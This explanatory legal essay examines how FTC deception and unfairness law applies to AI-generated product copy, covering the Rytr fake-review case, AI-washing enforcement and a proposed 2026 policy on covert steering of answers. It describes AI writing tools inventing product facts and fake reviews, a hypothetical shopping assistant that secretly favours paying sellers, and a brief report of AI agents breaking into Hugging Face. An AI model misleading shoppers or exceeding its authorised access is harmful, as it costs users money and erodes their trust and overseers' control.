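The FTC explained when silence is deceptive in *International Harvester* (*Federal Trade Commission Decisions*, 1984). Hot fuel could shoot out of the tank of some Harvester tractors if the operator opened the cap while the engine was hot or running. The record contained more than 90 such incidents and at least one death. The company knew of the pattern by 1955 but did not send its customers a fully effective warning until 1980.

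A *half-truth* is a statement made misleading by what it leaves out. The FTC's examples include Geritol, a medicine containing vitamins and iron. Its maker advertised that it could reduce tiredness and did not disclose that most tiredness has other causes. Sellers of baldness cures also left out that most baldness is hereditary and that no treatment works on it. Advertising a watch case as round-the-clock protection would be a half-truth if the case blocks the watch's charging socket.

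Sellers can also deceive people about a subject they never mention, if the product's appearance or the circumstances of the sale lead buyers to assume something false. The FTC has upheld charges against sellers who did not disclose that an apparently new product was used, that imitation wood was really paper, or that a book was abridged. Offering a product for sale also implies that it is reasonably fit for its purpose. In a hypothetical example from the FTC, the manufacturer of an economy car with a top speed of 35 miles per hour would have to disclose that limit, because buyers assume that any car can reach at least 55.

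Sometimes, though, a seller stays silent about a fact when neither its words nor the circumstances have given buyers a false idea. The FTC calls this a *pure omission* and does not treat it as deceptive. It can still be unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits. The FTC treated Harvester's silence about fuel eruptions as unfair rather than deceptive. Selling a tractor implies that it is free of gross safety hazards, but not of every improbable danger, and the eruptions were very rare. But they did terrible harm when they happened, and operators who had never heard of them had no reason to take precautions.

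The FTC had already relied on unfairness some years earlier, when it required home insulation advertisers to disclose a standard measure of how well their product insulates. The FTC explains in the deception statement that there had been no standard way to measure this, so buyers could not reasonably avoid choosing badly.

### Why a pitch need not name the material

The untrained model's pitch for the watch case, "Protect your Garmin Fenix 5X", is a pure omission about the material. The FTC rejected a proposed requirement for nutrition disclosures, reasoning that the need for them would depend on an advertisement's nutritional claims. By the same reasoning, a seller who makes no claims about the material does not have to name it.

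Not naming the material is unlikely to be unfair either. A shopper who cares about it can ask the seller or choose a different case, and someone who buys the wrong one loses only a few dollars.

The same silence could be deceptive with a different photograph or a different sentence. If the case is plastic but the photograph shows a brown, grained surface with stitching along the edge, many shoppers would assume it is leather, just as buyers of the imitation wood could assume that it was wood. The seller would have to correct that assumption. If the case contains latex and the model generates the phrase "gentle on every wrist", the phrase is a half-truth for anyone with a latex allergy.

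### A refurbished watch without the word "refurbished"

Leaving out a fact is riskier with the Samsung smartwatch in El and Zou's sample product entry. The title ends with "(Renewed)", Amazon's label for pre-owned and refurbished goods. The description begins by calling the product "pre-owned or refurbished" and explains that suppliers inspect and test such products after customers return them or trade them in. Here is an invented pitch that a model could write from that entry:

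> The Samsung Galaxy Watch Active2 tracks your run with GPS and measures your heart rate. This is the 40 mm international version in Aqua Black, with an aluminium bezel and Bluetooth. Qualified suppliers have inspected and tested it. If you aren't satisfied, you can get a replacement or a refund.

If the entry is accurate, every sentence in the pitch is true. The pitch leaves out the water resistance mentioned in the title, because a watch that has been opened for repair may no longer be as watertight as a new one. A checker that looked only for invented facts would pass the pitch, but a shopper could read all of it without learning that the watch is second-hand.

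Most people who see a watch advertised with no mention of its condition will assume it's new. The FTC has brought cases over this assumption. One involved rebuilt television tubes that contained used parts. In another, the car dealer Peacock Buick sold late-model cars without fully disclosing that they had been rental or driver-training vehicles. The FTC reasoned that when such a car sells for close to its list price, some buyers will assume it has had no earlier use that might substantially reduce its value.

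The sentence about inspection makes the watch pitch worse. According to the product entry, the suppliers inspect the watch because a previous customer returned it. The pitch omits the return, so the sentence sounds like a description of factory quality control and encourages buyers to believe the watch is new. This makes the pitch a half-truth as well as a misleading silence.

The missing fact is also material, because a previous owner affects what the watch is worth and how long it may last. The FTC presumes materiality when a seller knew, or should have known, that an ordinary consumer would need the omitted information to evaluate the product. This seller would have difficulty claiming not to know about the previous owner, since that information is in the first line of the description. If new watches of the same model cost more, the price difference would be further evidence of materiality.

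The seller might defend the paragraph by pointing to the rest of the listing. The FTC judges the net impression of the whole advertisement, and many shoppers would notice "(Renewed)" in the title above the paragraph. Others would miss it because it comes after 21 other words, or would not know that "Renewed" means used. A very low price might warn some of them. The defence is plausible on the product page, but far from certain to succeed. It fails if the seller also runs the paragraph as a social media ad, where the title doesn't appear.

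### What makes a disclosure clear enough

The FTC's *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements* (2015) mainly concerns advertisements disguised as news or reviews, but it draws on general principles. In it, the FTC adopts a court's formula that a disclosure must be noticeable and clear enough to change the apparent meaning of the claims and leave people with an accurate impression. The agency therefore looks at what reasonable consumers actually understand, not just whether the right words are somewhere on the page.

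The disclosure also generally has to accompany the claim it corrects. If the social media ad gives the impression that the watch is new, and the shopper learns otherwise only after clicking through to the product page, the correction comes too late, even though the shopper hasn't paid yet.

In the Green Guides, the FTC recommends writing disclosures in plain language and sufficiently large type, placing them close to the claim, and avoiding anything nearby that contradicts or distracts from them. This advice would suit other products equally well. A pitch that mentions "refurbished" once and then promises "that brand-new watch feeling" might well contradict or distract from its own disclosure.

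The more a disclosure changes an advertisement's message, the more prominent it must be. The company Litton advertised the results of a survey of independent service technicians. The FTC accepted fine print for disclosing that the technicians serviced "Litton and one other brand", because this had limited relevance. It did not accept fine print for disclosing that the survey covered only agencies authorised by Litton, because this undermined the headline. Disclosing that a watch has had a previous owner changes the message of its advertisement at least as much.

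A disclosure can also be too vague to make people care. In 1963 Harvester's manuals for its new tractors began warning against removing the fuel cap from a hot or running machine. The warning did not mention that fuel might shoot out, and the FTC concluded that readers took it less seriously as a result. "Renewed" is accurate but has a similar weakness, because a shopper who doesn't know Amazon's programme may not realise why it matters.

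The seller can solve the problem by opening the pitch with "This refurbished Samsung Galaxy Watch Active2". "Refurbished" is a plain word, and putting it at the start lets buyers see it right away and understand the later sentence about inspection correctly.

A general disclaimer would achieve much less. Suppose the seller prints "AI wrote this description, and it may contain errors" under every pitch. A shopper who reads this still doesn't know that the watch is used, or that "silicone" is the word to doubt in the other pitch. The FTC has warned that pro forma disclaimers may not cure a deceptive message. In the Listerine case, for example, a statement that the mouthwash offered no absolute prevention did not correct the false impression that it prevents colds.

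## Unfairness, and who answers for generated copy

A seller who calls a polyurethane watch case silicone, or doesn't mention that a watch is used, deceives buyers. Section 5 also forbids *unfair* practices, and the FTC can prove unfairness without finding a misleading statement. The FTC could therefore use unfairness against companies that never address the shopper, such as the makers of AI writing tools. It tried this against one such company, Rytr, in 2024, but reversed itself in late 2025.

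### The three parts of the test

Under 15 U.S.C. § 45(n), a practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. This test came out of a fight over the FTC's power. In 1964 the agency listed three signs of unfairness: injury to consumers, conflict with public policy, and immoral or unscrupulous conduct. The Supreme Court quoted the list with apparent approval in 1972, and the FTC then used it to propose sweeping rules, often with little evidence of injury. In a paper published by the FTC, J. Howard Beales, a former director of its consumer protection bureau, gives the most notorious example, an attempt to ban all advertising directed at children. The *Washington Post* called the agency the "National Nanny", and at one point Congress withheld its funding,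 shutting it down for several days.

In December 1980 the FTC responded with a policy statement that made unjustified consumer injury the main test and dropped immorality as a separate ground. When Congress put the test into the statute, it let the FTC keep citing established public policy as evidence, but not as an independent basis for finding a practice unfair.

The 1980 statement explains each condition. A substantial injury is more than trivial or speculative, and usually involves money, health or safety. A small harm to many people can qualify. The FTC expects shoppers to avoid injury by comparing products and choosing for themselves, so it steps in only when a seller creates or exploits an obstacle to that choice. The benefits can include a lower price, for instance when the seller saves money by not presenting complex technical data. The FTC also considers the burdens a remedy would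 place on society, including paperwork and weaker incentives to innovate.

### Small losses, unchecked facts and cheap listings

The seller whose model calls every soft watch case silicone is wrong in 100 of 1,000 listings. Suppose each of those listings sells 500 cases, and each buyer pays $3 more than a polyurethane case is worth to them. Each buyer loses little, but together they lose $150,000.

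The FTC has treated small losses spread across many customers as substantial. The pest-control company Orkin had promised customers a fixed annual fee for termite protection, then raised it on 207,000 contracts. Each customer paid only about $7 more a year, but Orkin took in over $7.5 million. The FTC found the increase unfair, although Orkin had not deceived anyone when it signed the contracts.

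The buyers of the watch case could have protected themselves by emailing the seller, but someone who has just read "silicone" has no reason to ask what the case is made of. The 1980 statement says that people could in theory avoid almost any injury by hiring experts to test products first, but that this may cost individual consumers too much. A correct specification table on the same page would help the seller's argument somewhat, because a shopper who cared about the material could have checked it.

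Generated listings also have benefits. A small shop can describe goods it would otherwise have listed with only a title and a photograph, and some of the savings may reach buyers as lower prices. How much these benefits count depends on how broadly one defines the practice. If the practice is "writing listings with AI", the FTC would weigh the benefits of all 1,000 listings against the harm from 100. If it is "publishing a material that nobody confirmed", the only benefit is the effort saved by not checking.

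Gillis, Stacy and colleagues (2025) prefer the narrower definition in *Algorithmic UDAP* (unfair or deceptive acts or practices). Their paper is mostly about discrimination in lending, but they face the same choice, and they warn that counting an AI system's overall efficiency would excuse many harmful practices. Suppose confirming the material costs $5 per listing. Checking all 1,000 listings would cost $5,000 and prevent $150,000 in losses, so the practice is clearly unfair under the narrower definition. But if each wrong listing sold only ten cases, the losses would be $3,000, less than the cost of the checks, and the seller would have a decent defence.

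### When unfairness adds something to deception

That defence works only against a charge of unfairness. Beales describes deception as a subset of unfairness in which the FTC presumes that a material falsehood either has no benefits or would have been very cheap to avoid. The seller with ten sales per listing could therefore win on unfairness and still lose on deception. When a pitch contains a false express claim, adding an unfairness charge only gives the FTC more to prove.

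Unfairness becomes useful when a practice does harm without misleading anyone. Suppose a watch case contains latex, and the product description warns people with allergies. The model leaves the warning out of its copy and writes nothing else about skin or materials. Unless shoppers assume such cases are free of latex, this is a pure omission and not deceptive. It could still be unfair. A severe allergic reaction is a serious injury even if very few buyers suffer one, those buyers had no way to know of the danger, and the warning would have taken one line. The FTC reasoned similarly about the rare fuel eruptions in International Harvester's tractors.

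Beales also sees a risk in avoiding the unfairness test. If the FTC strains to find an implied claim so that it can use deception as a shortcut, it may suppress truthful advertising without considering its benefits.

### The seller, the agency and the marketplace

The seller who publishes a pitch is responsible for its claims, whether an employee, an agency or a model wrote them. An individual officer, however, is liable for the company's violation only if they had some knowledge of the practice and either took part in it or had the authority to control it, according to court decisions cited in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024). An owner who reads complaints about invented materials and leaves the system running would probably meet that standard.

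Under a theory called *means and instrumentalities*, someone who gives others the means to deceive the public also violates Section 5. Ferguson, who wrote his dissent as a commissioner and now chairs the FTC, traces the theory to a 1922 Supreme Court case about Winsted Hosiery, a clothing company that falsely labelled its goods as wool. The shops that bought the clothes knew the truth, so the company argued that it had deceived nobody. The Court held it responsible anyway, because it had given the shops the means to defraud their customers.

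The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, its 2025 decision in the Rytr case, recognises at least three situations in which the theory may apply:

- A supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material, and they use it on consumers. The Regina company, for example, gave retailers a misleading list price that they repeated to shoppers.
- The product or service is inherently deceptive. Ferguson's examples include mislabelled art.
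- The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to violate Section 5. The Waltham Watch Company licensed its famous name to a firm that used it to mislead buyers about who had made its clocks. Waltham knew and did nothing.

An advertising agency that delivers a finished pitch containing the word "silicone" looks a lot like Regina, because it wrote the misleading claim itself. Ferguson quotes an earlier FTC statement that the originator of a false claim is liable if it passes the claim on "with knowledge or reason to expect" that consumers may be deceived. An agency that gave its model no information about the material has reason to expect some of the resulting claims to be false. It would be in a better position if it marked every unsupported detail and asked the client to confirm it.

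A marketplace that only hosts the listing is further removed. The nearest standard in Ferguson's dissent concerns affiliates, outside marketers who promote a company's products. Under that standard, the company is liable for an affiliate's deception only if it knows about the deception and either takes part in it or fails to stop it despite having the power to. By analogy, a marketplace would not be liable just for hosting a false listing, but it might be if it ignored specific complaints about the listing. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which limits websites' liability for material that other people supply, may also protect the marketplace.

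These protections fit less well when the marketplace's own tool wrote the copy. Amazon's listing tool can fill in details the seller didn't provide, and Amazon then displays the result to shoppers. Sellers agree that they have reviewed the text, which strengthens Amazon's position, but Amazon's role is still closer to an ad agency's than to that of a company renting out shelf space.

### The complaint against Rytr

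A company that only makes the writing tool is harder to hold liable under Section 5, because it doesn't sell the watch case and may never learn what its customers publish.

Rytr LLC sold an online "writing assistant" with 43 uses, including emails, blog posts, product descriptions and Google search ads. A subscription cost $9 a month for 100,000 characters or $29 for unlimited text. The FTC's *Complaint*, announced in September 2024, concerned only one of these uses, "Testimonial & Review". A user chose a tone and a level of creativity, entered a few keywords and received up to three draft reviews to copy.

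The FTC alleged that the drafts contained specific and often material details unrelated to the user's input. In one session the user typed only "this product" and "dog shampoo", and the tool wrote a review in the voice of a delighted dog owner whose pet smelled better, shed less and had a shinier coat. Another user asked for a review of a roof inspection and got one written as if by a customer who was "a roofer by trade" and had used the company for over two years. The tool gave a replica Gucci bag a capacity of eight litres and a hard shell.

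These are fabricated attributes, like the silicone in the watch-case pitch, but the review also falsely implies that the writer has used the product. Even if the shampoo does reduce shedding, a review by someone who never bought it is fake.

The complaint also included usage figures from Rytr's records. Twenty-four subscribers had each generated over 10,000 reviews, and 114 had each generated over 1,000. One subscriber produced more than 83,000 reviews of packing and moving services. Another produced over 39,200 reviews of "replica" designer handbags and watches in December 2022 alone, or more than 1,200 a day.

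The FTC charged that Rytr had provided the means and instrumentalities to deceive and, separately, that offering the review service was itself unfair. It claimed that the service had "no or de minimis" legitimate use, so its only likely purpose was to help people post fake reviews. It argued that shoppers would waste money and honest competitors would lose sales, and that nobody could avoid the harm because nobody could tell the fake reviews from real ones.

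The first charge was unusual because the Rytr complaint didn't allege that anybody actually deceived consumers. Kelley Drye's *Amidst AI Crackdown Hype, FTC Stakes Out Aggressive New Position on Unfairness* explains that the FTC typically combines a means-and-instrumentalities charge with such an allegation.

### The two dissents

Three of the five commissioners supported the complaint. Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak voted against it, and each wrote a dissent that the other joined.

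Ferguson concentrated on means and instrumentalities. The complaint did not identify any published review written with Rytr, deceptive or not. Rytr itself had made no false statement, and its tool could help an honest customer draft an honest review. He argued that if a product violates Section 5 merely because someone might use it to deceive, then pencils, printers and word processors violate it too. He compared the tool with the Betamax video recorder, which could copy television programmes illegally but also had lawful uses. The Supreme Court held that selling the recorder did not violate copyright law.

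Ferguson accepted that toolmakers can sometimes be liable. He wrote that he might have supported the complaint if Rytr's tool really had no legitimate use. When a product has both lawful and unlawful uses, he would require proof that the supplier knew, or had reason to know, that the customer would use it to break the law. He also raised the First Amendment's protection of speech, because Rytr's product helps people write.

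The second dissent addressed the unfairness charge. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2024) called the alleged injury speculative because the FTC had no evidence that anyone had posted a draft. The complaint treated drafts as final reviews, but Rytr users could compare up to three versions and edit the text before posting it.

She argued that even an inaccurate draft can be useful. Someone reviewing dog shampoo might not think to mention shedding. If they read in the draft that shedding had decreased, they might remember that their own dog's had increased and correct the sentence. The published review would then be more informative than one written without help. The complaint gave no weight to such benefits or to the time the tool saves honest reviewers.

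### The order and its reversal

Rytr settled without admitting or denying the allegations. It had already stopped offering the review feature by the time of the dissents. The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued on 16 December 2024, banned the company for 20 years from selling any service dedicated to generating reviews or promoted for that purpose. Rytr could keep selling its other writing tools, including the one for product descriptions.

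The FTC asked for public comments before making the order final. Consumer Reports (2024) supported the order, arguing that the likely use of the service would lead to substantial and foreseeable injury. SIIA, a software industry association, warned in its *Letter to FTC on Rytr Order* (2024) of a chilling effect on the entire AI industry. The FTC (2024) replied that the case was narrow. It said the case depended on the ease and scale of the service and on what particular subscribers had done with it, and did not mean that every company offering to generate reviews was breaking the law.

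The FTC set aside the Rytr order on 22 December 2025, after about a year, with Rytr's consent. By then Ferguson was chairman, and the White House, in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, had told the FTC to review its past orders and, where appropriate, seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*, the decision was the agency's first action to implement the plan.

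The decision adopts most of the dissents' reasoning. The FTC concluded that Rytr fitted none of the three recognised situations for means and instrumentalities liability. The complaint did not allege that Rytr itself had created deceptive marketing material. The tool was not inherently deceptive, because customers could use it for honest first drafts. The usage figures came closest to showing knowledge, but the complaint never alleged that Rytr knew or should have known that subscribers were using the reviews to deceive, or even that anyone had published them.

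The unfairness charge failed because the complaint did not adequately allege a likely injury or show that any harm outweighed the benefits. The FTC then reasoned that an order without a violation protects nobody, so any burden it places on innovation is undue. The appeal to the AI Action Plan therefore depends on the legal conclusion that the complaint described no violation. If the complaint did describe one, the order had a benefit to weigh against the burden.

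No court ruled on the theory, which three commissioners accepted in 2024 and a two-member Commission rejected in 2025. A later Commission could revive it, though a judge would probably ask why the agency had changed its position twice.

### Which side had the better case

The original complaint is strongest on the volume of reviews. An honest person might use Rytr to review a dog shampoo, a roofer and a few dozen other purchases, but it is very hard to imagine an honest reason for generating 1,200 reviews a day of replica luxury goods. The statute also covers practices that are *likely* to cause injury, so the FTC doesn't have to wait until shoppers have lost money. The order left Rytr's general writing tools alone, so the comparison with banning pencils seems exaggerated.

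However, we can infer little about other users from the heavy users. The complaint reports that 630 subscribers had generated over 100 reviews each, but not how many had generated one or two. If there were thousands of occasional users, the claim that the service had almost no legitimate use was probably wrong. The FTC also had access to Rytr's records but apparently could not point to one published fake review. That is a serious gap, although matching a draft to an anonymous review on another website may be difficult.

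The dissents were right about the complaint as the FTC wrote it, particularly the sweeping allegation about legitimate use. The 2025 decision is less convincing on two points. It cites the tool's ability to produce "genuine-sounding" reviews quickly as evidence of a legitimate use, but that ability is a benefit only if the reviews are true. It also gives little weight to the phrase "reason to know". If a company's records show that one account generated tens of thousands of reviews of replica handbags, the company has some reason to suspect how they will be used.

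The FTC could have brought a narrower case about those accounts. It would have had to show what Rytr's managers saw in the records and that at least some of the reviews reached the public. The remedy could then have been narrower too. The Consumer Federation of America and two other groups suggested that Rytr restrict output when a prompt is clearly meant to generate reviews in bulk. The FTC was defending its full ban at the time and did not adopt the idea.

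### When the customer is honest

Rytr's heaviest users may well have wanted fake reviews, but a seller who asks for a watch-case description usually wants a true one, and the model adds "silicone" without being asked. This makes a case against the toolmaker harder to make in one respect, because a product-description tool has obvious legitimate uses and its maker has no reason to think most customers intend to deceive.

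The toolmaker's position is weaker in another respect, because a model, unlike a pencil, can add a selling point that its user didn't think of. If the model added the false claim, one could argue that the toolmaker supplied deceptive marketing material, as Regina did. The 2025 decision seems to reject this argument by treating any deceptive text as something that customers might create with the tool. But it doesn't discuss the allegation that the details had no relation to what users had entered, which is the important allegation for sellers who never meant to make a false claim.

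The best reason for leaving responsibility with the seller is that only the seller has the product, the supplier's documents and the final decision to publish. That reason is weaker when the toolmaker also controls publication. A Rytr user had to copy a draft and paste it somewhere, whereas Google's system can show its new headlines to shoppers before the advertiser has seen them. The Rytr decision's description of an editable first draft doesn't fit Google's system well.

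### Ferguson's remarks in 2026

On 25 September 2026, two years after his dissent, Ferguson spoke at a Reuters event about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. That summer, OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that Ferguson objected to language that treats agents like people, because it helps companies escape liability. If somebody tells a tool to do something and it does it, he said, nobody would ask "what do we do about the tool?" PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026) summarises his position as a warning that businesses using agents remain responsible when something goes wrong.

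This is fairly consistent with Ferguson's position on Rytr, though it may sound stricter at first, because both place responsibility on whoever uses the tool. He had already written in the dissent that people who lie with AI deserve the same punishment as those who use "quill and parchment". Rytr supplied a tool to others, while OpenAI, although it also makes tools, was the user in this case because it was running its own agents.

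Ferguson's remarks suggest that the seller is responsible for generated sales copy. But in his example, the tool did what somebody told it to do. The seller of the watch case asked for an accurate paragraph and got one that included an invented material. The seller is still liable. Neither the remarks nor the Rytr decision fully answers whether the toolmaker shares that liability, and remarks at an event don't bind the FTC.

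Zweifel-Keegan also reports Ferguson's comment that "audit trails tell the real story", and infers that companies will need detailed logs of who authorised a task and what limits applied. This is Zweifel-Keegan's prediction, not an FTC rule. Still, a seller that keeps the product data, the instruction and the approver's name for each pitch will find it much easier to show what it relied on.

### Do these laws reach hallucinations?

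Gillis and colleagues argue that some *hallucinations*, plausible statements by a model that the facts don't support, meet the legal definition of deception. Consumers increasingly ask AI systems for advice, and companies in fields such as tax preparation and healthcare have built chatbots into their services. If a chatbot gives a reasonable customer a false answer about something material, that answer meets every element of deception. The paper supports this with legal reasoning. Its simulations test lending models for discrimination, so they don't show how often chatbots mislead people.

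The paper also argues that warnings such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" are unlikely to protect a company, because people may still reasonably rely on an answer that sounds authoritative. In a case against the fuel-card company FleetCor, a court found that disclaimers in tiny print did not correct the overall impression given by its advertisements.

The Rytr decision came out in the same month as the paper. It doesn't refute the argument, but it limits whom the argument can reach:

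| Who produces the false statement | Who receives it | Effect of the Rytr reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| A shop's own chatbot | The shopper | Little, because the shop is making the claim itself |
| A writing tool, in a pitch that the seller publishes | First the seller, then the shopper | The seller remains liable, but the toolmaker is hard to reach without proof that it knew or had reason to know |
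| A general-purpose chatbot that a shopper asks about a product | The shopper | Unclear, because no seller stands between the company and the shopper |

The general-purpose chatbot is the hardest of these cases. Its maker communicates directly with the consumer, so it can't argue that somebody else published the statement. But the maker isn't selling the watch case, and a court might not treat every generated answer as the company's own claim about the product, a question that *Algorithmic UDAP* doesn't resolve.

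Disclaimers also work differently when the reader is a seller. A warning that a writing tool's output may be wrong supports the toolmaker's position that its product is a drafting aid. But a seller who has read "check important info" and publishes the copy unchecked can hardly claim to have had a reasonable basis for it.

State law may matter more if the FTC keeps its present view. Gillis and colleagues point out that all fifty states have statutes similar to the FTC Act, and that these generally let both consumers and the state sue. The Rytr decision interprets only the federal Act, though state judges may find it persuasive. A state attorney general could bring a similar case against the maker of another review generator, but would face the objection Ferguson and Holyoak raised if no fake review had been published.

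## What the FTC has charged and proposed on AI since 2024

Rytr was an unusual target because the FTC objected to text that a model had written. Most of the agency's AI cases instead concern *AI washing*, meaning false or unsupported advertising claims about what an AI product is or can do.

In September 2024 the FTC announced five AI cases, including one against Rytr, under the name Operation AI Comply. Mondaq describes the operation, which began under the previous chair, Lina Khan, as a pledge to combat AI washing. The FTC has continued to bring such cases under her successor, Andrew Ferguson. In July 2026 it proposed a policy statement that would apply Section 5 to how AI companies design their systems' answers.

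### What was false in each case

| Company | What it claimed | The FTC's objection |
|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay | Its chatbot could do a lawyer's work | The company had not tested this |
| Workado | Its tool detected AI-written text with 98 percent accuracy | Accuracy was far lower on most kinds of text |
| IntelliVision | Its facial recognition had no racial or gender bias | The company lacked evidence |
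| Evolv | Its scanners found weapons and ignored harmless items | They missed some weapons and flagged harmless items |
| Air AI | Businesses that bought its conversational AI would make large sums | The earnings claims were false or unsupported |
| Cox Media Group | Its AI used people's conversations to target advertising | The AI capability did not exist |

The advocacy groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) cite most of these cases in joint comments as examples of Section 5 applied correctly. Each case concerned what a company had told its customers about a product.

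DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". It told customers they could generate valid legal documents and sue without hiring a lawyer. According to the FTC, the company employed no lawyers and had never tested whether the chatbot's work was as good as a lawyer's. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to warn past subscribers about the service's limitations. The order, issued in January 2025, also bars it from claiming that the service performs like a professional unless it has evidence.

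The FTC could rely on the company's failure to test what it advertised, so it did not need to find any bad legal documents, though the chatbot may well have produced some. The same rule applies to a seller who describes a product as "silicone" without checking.

Workado had some basis for its accuracy figure, but it advertised its detector for a wide range of writing after training the underlying model mainly on essays and scholarly papers. Outside academic writing, accuracy fell to about 53 percent, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. Random guessing would get 50 percent on an even mix of human and machine text.

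Workado's order prohibits accuracy claims without competent and reliable evidence. The FTC is still working out what that means for AI products, and in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), Crowell & Moring expects the agency to require information about how the company trained and tested the model. A company that sells a tool for writing product descriptions should expect the same treatment. If it tested the tool only on electronics with long specification sheets, it can't advertise the accuracy figure from that test to a clothing seller who gives the tool only a photograph and three keywords.

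In the case that Cox Media Group settled in 2026, Cox and two smaller firms had sold advertisers a service that supposedly used AI to pick up conversations through people's devices. The FTC alleged that the firms had invented this capability. It also rejected the claim that people had opted in, because clicking through mandatory terms of service is not opt-in consent. The three firms agreed to pay $930,000, of which Cox owed $880,000, and to stop misrepresenting their AI and data collection. The misled customers were businesses, which Section 5 protects when they are buyers.

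### No case yet over a product fact that a model invented

None of these cases involves a seller whose model added a false detail to a sales pitch, and the FTC doesn't appear to have brought such a case. The Rytr case came closest, but the FTC charged the company that made the AI tool, the text consisted of reviews, and the agency later set the order aside.

The absence of such a case is weak evidence that sellers are safe. The FTC wouldn't need to mention in its complaint who or what wrote the false claim, so such a case could look like any other advertising case. The agency also has limited staff and tends not to pursue cheap products.

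### What an order can require

An FTC order usually does more than ban the original claim. For example, Evolv had to let certain schools cancel their contracts, and Workado had to email eligible customers about the settlement.

The FTC can also require corrective advertising when a false belief is likely to outlast the advertisement that created it. According to the Practising Law Institute (2025), the maker of Listerine had to advertise that the mouthwash "will not help prevent colds or sore throats or lessen their severity", and the oil company Unocal had to mail notices to credit card holders who had received unsupported claims about its high-octane fuels.

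For the watch case, an email telling past buyers that it is polyurethane would probably be enough. This matters most to anyone who chose silicone for a medical reason. A broader order could prohibit the seller from publishing claims about any product's materials without evidence, regardless of what software wrote them.

### When a seller has to pay

Until 2021 the FTC often asked federal courts to make companies return money to their customers. It relied on section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets a court issue an injunction. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), a case about a payday lender, the Supreme Court held unanimously that this section doesn't authorise courts to order repayment.

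The FTC can still obtain refunds under Section 19, but the conditions are stricter. If a company has broken one of the agency's consumer protection rules, the FTC can go straight to court. Its August 2025 complaint against Air AI, for example, alleged violations of rules on telemarketing and business opportunities as well as Section 5. If no rule covers a deceptive practice, the FTC must first obtain a final order in an administrative proceeding, then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

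This second condition would protect many sellers of generated copy, because a court is unlikely to call an unnoticed mistake dishonest. The FTC has a much better chance of recovering money if the seller has read twenty complaints about the material and left the listing up. In Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, it may have no chance, because it first needs an order from an administrative proceeding, and the *Intuit* decision bars such proceedings over deceptive advertising. Companies can still agree to pay in a settlement, as DoNotPay and Cox did.

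Civil penalties are separate from refunds. They go to the government, and a first violation of Section 5 doesn't normally carry one. The FTC can seek them in three situations:

- The company violates a final order that already applies to it.
- The company knowingly breaks an FTC rule, such as the 2024 rule against fake reviews.
- The company knows that the FTC has already found the same practice unlawful in a litigated case against somebody else.

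The FTC sends companies formal notices describing practices it has found unlawful, so that it can later show the companies knew those practices were unlawful. In April 2023 it sent about 670 companies a notice that covered making product claims without adequate support. A company that received this notice and then published a model's material claims without checking them could face a penalty, although it might argue that it didn't know what the model had written.

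Penalties can be large compared with the harm. The maximum in 2025 was $53,088 per violation. In the earlier example, a seller published 100 false listings and buyers lost $150,000. If a court counted each listing as a violation, the maximum penalty would be about $5.3 million. Courts consider culpability, ability to pay and other factors, and may award far less. If no rule, earlier order or notice applied, the same seller might pay the FTC nothing.

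### Who else can sue

Buyers can't sue under the FTC Act, but they can often sue under similar state laws, alone or as a class. Many of those laws also let state attorneys general seek refunds and penalties without the obstacles the FTC faces. Competitors can sue under the Lanham Act. A company that makes real silicone watch cases could ask a court to stop the false listing and award damages for lost sales. It would have to show that the falsehood mattered to buyers and was likely to hurt its business, but because the claim is express, it generally wouldn't need a consumer survey to prove what the listing meant. A small seller may be more likely to face a lawsuit from a rival or a class of buyers than an action by the FTC.

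### The proposed statement of July 2026

On 1 July 2026 the FTC published its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*. According to Inside Privacy (2026), the AI-washing cases concerned what companies claimed their AI could do, while the proposal concerns whether companies design their systems to pursue goals that users don't know about.

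The FTC's draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) responds to Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed in December 2025. The order directed the FTC to explain how Section 5 applies to state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs of AI models". The FTC approved the draft by a vote of 2–0 and accepted comments until 31 July 2026. The Federal Register still described it as proposed at the end of August, and the agency doesn't appear to have adopted a final version since. A final version would explain how the FTC intends to enforce Section 5 but would not create new legal duties.

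According to the law firm Steptoe, the FTC reasons that AI companies, by marketing their systems as tools for solving problems, represent openly or by implication that the systems aim for the best output the technology allows. Users trust this and usually accept the answers without checking them. On this reasoning, a company misleads users if it deliberately steers the answers toward another objective without telling them. As in any deception case, the company's motive is irrelevant.

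The FTC's main example is a company that secretly trains its model to alter factual answers to correct what the company considers "historical injustices". The FTC also mentions companies that change answers because of public pressure or a state law. Neither refusing to produce speech that the First Amendment doesn't protect nor imposing limits for cybersecurity would count as deceptive steering.

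A company can avoid the problem by telling users what the system prioritises. According to Frankfurt Kurnit (2026), an advertising law firm, the FTC would not accept a disclaimer in the terms of service, and probably not one that appears once and then moves into fine print. The ordinary law of disclosures applies to a system's goals as it does to a product's features, so the further the system departs from what users expect, the more prominent and persistent the disclosure has to be.

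### A shopping assistant that favours sponsors

The draft's examples are mostly political, but it would also cover commercial steering. In its central sentence, as quoted by the Cato Institute, which opposes the draft, the FTC objects to steering "toward unexpected objectives", and earning a commission can be such an objective.

Suppose a shopper asks an AI assistant for the cheapest silicone case for a Garmin Fenix 5X. The assistant has access to one for $12 and another for $19, whose maker pays $4 for each sale. Its operator has instructed it to favour paying sellers, so it recommends the $19 case. It describes the case accurately, but the shopper pays $7 more than necessary.

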